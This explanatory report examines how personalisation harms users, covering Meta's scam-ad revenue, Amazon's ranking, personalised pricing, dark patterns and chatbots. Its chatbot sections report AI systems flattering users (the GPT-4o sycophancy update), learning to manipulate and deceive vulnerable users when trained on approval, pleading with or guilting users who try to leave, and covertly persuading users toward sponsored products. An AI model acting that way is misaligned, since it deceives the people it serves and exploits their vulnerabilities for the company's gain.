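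Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016. The rightward direction may therefore not be due to Elon Musk, who bought the company in autumn 2022. Right-wing posts may have attracted more engagement, in which case a ranking formula with no political aim could have had a political effect.

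## How does personalisation cost users money?

Financial losses are easier to count than changes in mood or hostility. Companies can cost users money by showing them fraudulent advertisements, ranking profitable products above better ones, setting prices according to what each person will pay, or designing pages that lead people to spend more than they meant to. Internal documents and court rulings establish that companies do some of these things, but for others the evidence so far shows only that they have the technology.

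### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

The best evidence on fraudulent advertising comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint the articles in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

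Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. The $16 billion also includes revenue from ads for illegal gambling and other banned products, so it isn't an estimate of fraud revenue alone.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software accurately gave 100 advertisers a 90% chance each, about 90 would be fraudsters, and all 100 would keep advertising. A high threshold is defensible because a mistaken ban can ruin a small business, but Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had already caught. It blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

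#### How the auction treats a suspected scammer

In 2024 Meta began charging more to suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold, a measure it called "penalty bids". A simplified auction shows the effect. Each advertiser's score is its bid per click times the predicted chance that the viewer clicks. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. (Meta's real formula also takes account of an ad's quality.)

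Suppose a shoe shop's ad scores 2 cents with every viewer and a bookshop's ad scores 1.6 cents. A fake investment scheme bids $3 per click because one victim may bring in thousands of dollars. The penalty halves the score of the scheme's ad.

| Viewer | Chance of clicking the scam | Scam's score before penalty | Result without penalty | Result with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 0.4% | 1.2¢ | Shoe shop wins, pays 1.6¢ | Shoe shop wins, pays 1.6¢ |
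| Curious | 1% | 3¢ | Scam wins, pays 2¢ | Shoe shop wins, pays 1.6¢ |
| Has clicked on scams before | 2% | 6¢ | Scam wins, pays 2¢ | Scam wins, pays 4¢ |

The penalty protects the curious viewer, but the scam still reaches the person most likely to fall for it. The platform also earns twice as much from showing it to that person, so it loses money only if there are more than five curious viewers for every one who has clicked before. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

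The table also shows why clicking on one scam ad can lead a user to see more of them. A click raises the predicted chance that the user will click on similar ads, which raises those ads' scores. The system doesn't need to identify the ads as fraudulent or the user as gullible for this to happen. Meta's staff knew about this effect, according to the documents.

Automated tools can also make a scam more persuasive. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz used Meta's partner agencies to buy ads asking viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, and the ads reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's software suggested ten AI-generated variations, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to spend the budget on whichever performed best, but Horwitz declined.

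#### What stopping the ads would have cost

Meta's managers explicitly weighed enforcement against revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Managers expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to one document, the leadership decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denies that this was company policy.

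Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Its experience in China suggests it could have moved faster. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta disbanded the team after what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck", and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always temporary and Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

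Another remedy is to check every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Meta found in tests that scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29% where governments required such checks, as in Taiwan and Singapore. But the ad system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved there. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 96% fall in investment-scam ads over a year, though it had also introduced its own scanning system and a portal for complaints.

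Estimates of what users lose are rougher. The FTC says Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, and more on Facebook than on any other platform, according to Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). The total misses many losses because victims never report them, but it also includes scams that began with a message or a fake profile rather than an advertisement.

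#### Developments in 2026

In *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools, Deploys AI Technology to Fight Scammers and Protect People*, Meta (2026) said that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said that verification works best as part of a risk-based approach. Because the target is a share of revenue, it allows many small advertisers to remain unverified.

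The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) announced that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the EU. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta failed to assess the risk properly, detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk, or give users adequate tools for reporting them. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be more than $12 billion, far above the $1 billion Meta's managers had expected.

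ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year. That figure is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how many scam ads got through.

In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta knowingly used account data to help advertisers target vulnerable people, including the elderly. The documents Reuters saw support part of this allegation, as they show Meta knew that its system sent more scams to people who had clicked on them. The state still has to prove that Meta intended to help the fraudsters.

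*Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a similar class action by three users who say they were victims of cryptocurrency scams. In a case over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces, Meta has invoked Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what others post (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). It also argues that its terms of service don't promise to shield users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

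Meta has won at least one investor lawsuit over AI-powered scams on Facebook. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the investors' state claims. The ruling doesn't settle whether Meta's tools helped the scammers.

### Search results that favour the marketplace

A marketplace has a stronger incentive to steer buyers towards more expensive goods if it also sells advertising. Suppose a good phone charger costs $20 and the marketplace takes a 15% commission, or $3. A worse charger costs $24, and its seller pays 50 cents for each click on an advertisement. If one in five people who click buys the charger, the marketplace earns $3.60 in commission and $2.50 from advertising per sale, about twice what it earns from selling the better charger.

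*Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) simulated 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in four countries. Products ranked below 100th in the unpaid results sometimes appeared as sponsored results above the top unpaid ones. The top sponsored products usually cost more and were of poorer quality than the top unpaid products. Amazon labels sponsored results, so attentive shoppers can avoid them by scrolling further.

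Amazon also sells its own brands. Ranking these above comparable products from other sellers is called self-preferencing. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) examined the "related items" that Amazon recommends on product pages. Only 17 of the 5,352 products in the data were Amazon's own brands. These appeared an average of 46 times each among unpaid recommendations and 520 times each among sponsored ones. Products from other sellers averaged about 11 appearances in each category.

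Popularity could explain why Amazon's own-brand products did better in the unpaid recommendations, but it doesn't readily explain an elevenfold increase in the sponsored ones. Amazon evidently advertised its brands heavily. Other sellers can buy advertising too, but when Amazon buys a slot from itself, the money stays in the company, and its real cost is what another advertiser would have paid for the slot.

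The evidence is mixed on whether Amazon also favours its own brands in ordinary search results. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay reported in 2023 that Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features. But *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) found almost no evidence of self-preferencing in three countries. It measured each product's visibility across the whole marketplace rather than its position in individual searches. Neither method can fully account for information only Amazon has, such as how often customers return a product, so a high rank may sometimes reflect quality that outsiders can't observe.

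The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that it favours its own products over ones it knows to be better and fills search results with paid ads that make the service worse. They also allege that its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more irrelevant ads because these earned more than they cost in lost sales. Amazon says the case is wrong on the facts and the law, and that the practices at issue have given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. The judge scheduled a trial for February 2027.

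Little of this requires personal data. A marketplace can put an expensive product first for everyone, although knowing a shopper's habits helps it predict which sponsored product they will click.

### Personalised prices

With personalised pricing, a seller uses data about an individual to estimate what that person would pay, and sets the price accordingly. Insurers and lenders also charge people different prices, but largely because some customers cost more to serve. Many prices change without being personal. A taxi app may charge more when it rains, and an airline may raise fares as a flight fills up, but two people who make the same request at the same moment see the same price.

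Sellers can also change which products a person sees first, without changing any prices. In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings from a study of companies that supply pricing technology. These companies had at least 250 clients and could use data such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one example, a seller could show more expensive baby thermometers to someone it had identified as a new parent.

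The FTC staff relied partly on hypothetical examples, so their study mainly showed what the tools could do, not how often shops used them to raise prices. Two of the five commissioners, including the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, opposed publishing the findings at that stage. The law firm Alston & Bird says businesses and pricing experts have also criticised the term "surveillance pricing", which the agency used at the time.

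A later test showed that shoppers saw different prices for the same groceries, but not that the prices were personalised. In the test, which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported in December 2025, 437 volunteers checked the same items on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. At one shop in Washington, the price of a carton of eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

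Instacart replied that it had assigned prices at random to test them and had not used personal data. The volunteers' results were consistent with this. But random tests still make some people pay more, and sellers can use them to learn how much they can charge. Instacart ended the tests later that month. That same month, it agreed to pay the FTC $60 million to settle other complaints, including that it had advertised free delivery but still charged fees.

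The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood". It lists seven hypothetical cases that would raise concerns if the seller didn't disclose them. For example, a grocery chain might charge a household more for milk because several children live there, or a taxi app might charge more to people who haven't installed a rival's app.

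The proposal wouldn't ban personalised prices, which the FTC says it has no general power to do. Where people don't expect such prices, a business would have to say clearly that a price is personalised, what it is based on and what data was used. The commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and invited comments until 25 September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*.

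#### When personalised prices help buyers

Whether buyers gain from personalised pricing depends on the single price the seller would otherwise have charged everyone. Suppose a product costs $2 to supply and has ten possible buyers, some willing to pay $10 and the others $6.

Suppose a product costs the seller $2 to supply, and six of ten customers would pay $10 for it while the other four, who have less to spend, would pay $6. The most profitable single price is $10, which earns 6 × $8 = $48, compared with 10 × $4 = $40 at a price of $6, but the four then go without. A seller that can tell the groups apart could offer those four the product for $5.50. They would gain, the seller would earn more, and nobody would pay more than before.

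Now suppose only three would pay $10 and the other seven would pay $6. The best single price is $6, because everyone buys and the seller's profit is $40, compared with $24 at a price of $10. If the seller can identify the three and charge them $10, each of them pays $4 more, and no other buyer benefits.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) ran a field experiment on the prices that ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website, charges employers. They estimate that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off because the rest would lose more than this group gained.

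Competition can protect buyers, since a shop that overcharges someone may lose the sale to a rival. But this protection depends on which companies have the data. Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou (2024), cited by the FTC, show that buyers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can. From limited research, the FTC concludes that buyers become less likely to benefit as personalisation methods improve. In the extreme case, a monopolist that knew the most each person would pay could charge that price and take the entire benefit of every purchase.

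### Dark patterns and offers aimed at likely spenders

A dark pattern is an interface that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make, and it can work without any personal data. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published an experiment in 2021 in which nearly 2,000 Americans saw an offer for a data-protection plan. With a neutral design, 11% accepted. With a mild dark pattern, which made accepting easier than refusing, 26% did, and with an aggressive one, which put several obstacles in the way of refusing, 42% did. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version, so a company could test designs on different groups to find out whom to target.

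In the largest American case, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting payment details before it disclosed the terms. Days into the trial over the remaining claims, Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people.

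#### Loot boxes

Many games sell loot boxes, which contain a random item. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, getting it costs $200 on average. More than a third of players who spend $200 still won't have it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%). Some games price boxes in a virtual currency that players buy with real money, which makes the cost harder to see.

James Close and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders accounted for about half of the money spent. People who spent more tended to have more gambling problems (a correlation of 0.34) but not higher earnings (0.02). The surveys can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, but either way the game companies earn disproportionately from people at risk.

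Regulators have acted mainly against deception and sales to children. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that made players buy things by accident. The FTC also accused the maker of *Genshin Impact* of misleading players about the odds of winning rare prizes, among other allegations. The company disputed many of them but agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. The European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act may set further limits on such designs.

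Neither settlement established that a company had used predictions about individual players to decide whom to pressure. A patent granted to the games company Activision in 2017 describes a system that could do this. It would match a player with an expert who uses a weapon the player might want, to encourage the player to buy it. Activision said at the time that it had not used the system in any game, so the patent is evidence only that such targeting is technically possible.

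#### Gambling offers

The evidence of individual targeting is better in online gambling. In 2021 The New York Times described the records that the British betting company Sky Bet and its data suppliers held on one customer with a gambling addiction. After the customer stopped betting, marketing software labelled them as someone to "win back", and a model estimated how much they would be worth to the company if they returned. The customer also received promotional emails for slot games.

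Britain's data-protection regulator reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming in 2024 for sharing website visitors' data with advertising companies before they had a chance to refuse. The regulator had also investigated whether the company deliberately misused personal data to target vulnerable gamblers, and found no evidence that it did. But a model built to find former customers who are likely to return and spend heavily will tend to pick out people who have trouble stopping, even if nobody intends it to.

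## Do AI chatbots and shopping assistants inherit the same incentives?

People often tell a chatbot about weaknesses that a betting company would have to infer from their transactions. They describe their debts, illnesses and quarrels to get useful advice, and the company running the chatbot could use the same details to sell them something or keep them talking. Like social networks, chatbot companies compete for users, test new versions on them and increasingly sell advertising.

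### One answer instead of a list

A feed or a page of search results shows many items, so users can compare them and scroll past the advertisements. A chatbot often gives a single answer. If it recommends a hotel, the user may never learn which others it left out. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that the model that answers a question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them, and can adapt its wording to the user during the conversation.

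Conversations also reveal more than clicks do. Someone who lingers over a video about back pain may be in pain, studying medicine or just bored, but someone who asks a chatbot about it usually explains why. This could help users, because a company has less need to guess from people's behaviour when they say what they want.

Some of the information goes to other companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recorded the web traffic of 25 general-purpose chatbots and found that each prompt set off an average of 540 outgoing requests, 118 of them to known trackers. Google and Meta received the most. These counts don't show how much the requests reveal. *Tracking Conversations* (Wang, 2026) found that fifteen chatbots shared the web addresses or identifiers of conversations with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Several also exposed users' names or email addresses.

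### How user approval teaches a model to flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. The best-documented case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

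The company's account shows how approval can feed back into a model:

1. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each answer, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage with those for the old model.
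5. If the results look good, OpenAI launches the model, and users' ratings of it can help train the next one.

As with X's ranking score, the outcome depends on the weights. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If the chance of a thumbs-up is given a weight of 0.5 and added to the main score, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.00 to 0.95. If the weight rises to 0.7, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.13 to 1.08. OpenAI believes its changes had a similar effect, weakening the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

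The A/B test did not reveal the problem, partly because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether users liked the answers. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results are good.

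OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, so it seems more likely to have misread users than to have deliberately exploited them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

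Average approval would hardly reveal such targeting. If manipulation raised approval from 50% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users, the average would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. The GPT-4o case has since shown that a flattering model can pass a test on real users, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI also did not examine whether flattery makes people want more of it.

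### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Earlier research found that these chatbots can relieve loneliness. But most of the apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer or keep coming back.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model pose as a user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The companions tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played holding the user back. The rate was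 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies.

The researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with one of six replies, chosen at random, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

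| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A promise of "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |

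A company that judged replies by message count would rate the "one more thing" reply more than 15 times as high as the polite one. Curiosity explained why people in the "one more thing" group stayed, while anger led people to send more messages without keeping them much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

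The effect was small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds, and people had only just started using the chatbot. Someone attached to a companion chatbot for months might react more strongly, or might have learned to ignore such messages. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell at all, so the tactic would not come up every time. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, which a company would miss if it looked only at the length of each conversation.

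The audit doesn't show that the companies wrote these replies deliberately. A model trained on human writing may imitate a clingy partner without anyone asking it to, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI. But the result for Flourish shows that companion apps can politely let people leave.

#### The lawsuits

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). De Freitas and colleagues connect earlier legal disputes involving the company to the debate over whether companion apps are addictive. The bankruptcy also meant that users' private conversations could be sold, and 42 attorneys general objected to such a sale, according to TechSpot. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December 2026, though the sale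 still needed court approval. Character.AI stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would also receive user data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Most of these allegations concern dangerous answers and false assurances, not how long people use the chatbot. The allegation about delusions is the most closely related to engagement, because a model trained to give answers users like may agree with their false beliefs. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading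 age-specific protections".

### How advertising entered the assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. By the end of August, the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries.

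Before the launch, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers, that labels would distinguish the two, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. During the initial test, OpenAI did not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18 or near topics such as health and politics.

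ChatGPT's advertisements are chosen by a separate system from the one that writes its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model reads the conversation and picks possible advertisements. An auction then weighs bids by relevance, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes. Depending on the user's settings, the system can also use past chats and responses to advertisements. The advertising system therefore has access to conversations that advertisers can't see. If it learns from clicks as Meta's does, someone who clicks on one dubious offer could see more of them, though OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it will build protections against scams.

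Other companies have made different choices. Google places advertisements above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft shows advertisements in its assistant but separates them from the answer. Anthropic says its chatbot Claude will stay free of advertising.

In most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers now pay OpenAI for clicks or optimise for outcomes such as purchases. A short conversation that ends in a purchase can therefore earn OpenAI more than a long one that doesn't, which makes its promise about time spent easier to keep. Its promise of independent answers is harder to keep, because steering people towards advertisers could bring in more money. Outsiders can't fully check whether OpenAI keeps its answers separate from advertising, but none of the experiments described below shows that it has failed to do so.

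### Do people notice sponsored recommendations?

Salvi and colleagues tested what could happen without such a separation. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

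The detection score below is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
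| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own, but having the chatbot try to persuade people did. The warning and labels did not significantly weaken that effect. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still influenced far more people than placement alone, and few of them noticed.

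The experiment measured influence rather than harm. The sponsored books were no worse on average, and about the same share of people in every group kept their book instead of taking $1. Once Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups exposed to persuasion. Choosing a free book also involves less risk than choosing a loan or an insurance policy.

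The harm to users is clearer when the sponsored option is more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it. The paper repeated the test on twelve models and looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective short prompt cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open-source models and eliminated them on two OpenAI models. Asking for a table of the options can help, but only if users suspect that they need to.

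*LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising.

These results support OpenAI's decision to keep advertisements out of the answer itself. They also raise a question about the "Sponsored Agents" it began testing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how a user who clicks on an advertisement can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. This is fairer than hidden promotion because the user has chosen to talk to a seller, but in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people who knew about the promotion still picked a sponsored book.

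### When extra use costs the company money

A chatbot company has a reason to limit use that a social network largely lacks, because every answer requires fresh computation. A subscriber who asks twice as many questions pays the same fee but costs more to serve. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Reportedly, only 35 million of its 800 million weekly users had Plus or Pro subscriptions. OpenAI limits how much people can use the free version and lets free users opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer daily messages, which a company that wanted only to maximise use would not do.

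Advertising can make longer conversations profitable if it earns more per answer, on average, than the answer costs to produce. At the August rate, ChatGPT's advertisements earned about $1 a year per weekly user. Computing in 2025 cost at least $11 per weekly user, though that includes training models and serving paying customers. OpenAI probably has little to gain so far from prolonging free conversations just to show more advertisements, but cheaper computing or more valuable advertisements could change that.

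Chatbot companies that charge for subscriptions still have an incentive to keep users, as Netflix and Spotify do. Replika and Character.AI carried no advertising when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet both replied manipulatively to users' goodbyes more often than Chai, which carried ads. OpenAI released its flattering model more than nine months before it first showed advertisements.

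## Which design changes protect users, and what do they cost the platform?

A different business model can't be the whole remedy, because subscription companies also try to keep users who want to leave. Platforms can also change what the feed ranks by, how often it repeats a subject, how easily people can stop, and who controls the ranking. Some of these changes cost little or pay for themselves within months. Others protect people by reducing the time they spend on the platform, and a company funded by advertising can't easily recover the revenue it loses as a result.

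### Ranking by what people say they value

A non-engagement signal is ranking information other than engagement, such as survey answers, stated preferences or quality ratings. To collect survey answers, platforms put a question under a random sample of posts, for example "Is this post worth your time?" Most users never answer, so the platform trains a model on the answers it gets and predicts what everyone else would have said. The prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score:

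score = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ + v × s

Here, s is the predicted chance that the user would say in a survey that the item was worth their time, and v is the weight the platform gives it. Suppose video A, a long build-up to a disappointing ending, gets 0.50 from predicted engagement and has an s of 0.20. Video B, which shows how to mend a tap, gets 0.40 and has an s of 0.60. Without the new term, A ranks first. If v is 0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.70, so B ranks first, as it does for any v above 0.25.

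This method works only as well as its predictions. At the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A model that weak gives most items a score close to the average. If it predicted 35% and 45% for the two videos, v would have to exceed 1 for B to rank above A.

Even so, using predicted survey answers can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys of this kind.

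Meta has since extended the method to Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey question, "How well does this video match your interests?" Only 48.3% of the interests identified by the company's earlier rules of thumb were users' true interests. Meta now modestly boosts videos that its survey model predicts will match a user's interests and demotes those it predicts will not, according to a copy of the company's text on enggist. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that both matching and retention improved.

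How well a survey can protect users depends on the questions it asks. If it asks whether a video matches someone's interests, the answer can be yes even at two in the morning, when they would rather be asleep. Workshop participants also found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently, and that they rarely give a rating below four out of five. A company that keeps only the questions that improve retention may never ask those whose answers would give it reason to show people less.

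Quality ratings give each item the same score for every viewer. Paid raters or software judge, for instance, whether an item is clickbait, and the platform adds the score to its ranking formula. When Facebook removed some of its quality safeguards for a random group of users, the safeguards against clickbait and pages full of advertisements mattered most. It is harder to agree on ratings for political content, because some people see bias in items that others consider high quality.

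### What job seekers gained from a different objective

The choice of objective also matters on services that gain nothing from keeping people scrolling. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with the French public employment service. Job seekers, 18,947 in March 2022 and 30,973 in June 2023, each saw ten vacancies picked by a randomly assigned algorithm.

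One algorithm matched vacancies to people's stated preferences, such as occupation, distance and pay. Another selected vacancies that resembled successful past hires. The two rankings differed so much that the vacancy with the best hiring prospects came, on average, 2,027th in the ranking by stated preferences. In the first experiment, people rated a mixture of the two algorithms highest and clicked on its vacancies about 15% more often than on those chosen by stated preferences alone.

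For the second experiment, the researchers built two algorithms. One predicted which vacancies people would apply for, and the other combined those predictions with people's stated wishes and predictions of who would be hired. People applied for the vacancies these algorithms chose about twice as often as for vacancies chosen by stated wishes alone.

An application shows that someone thought a job worth applying for, but not how much they could expect to gain. Bied and colleagues therefore derived a welfare score from a model of job search:

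value = p × −ln(1 − a)

Here a is the chance that the person applies and p is the chance that an application succeeds. Suppose people apply for job A 5% of the time and 10% of those applications succeed, while they apply for job B 20% of the time and 2% succeed. A system that ranks by applications puts B first, but A has the higher value (0.0051 versus 0.0045).

By this measure, the combined algorithm came close to the best possible ranking, and the one that predicted applications did nearly as well. Behaviour that takes thought and effort, such as applying for a job, can therefore be a good target.

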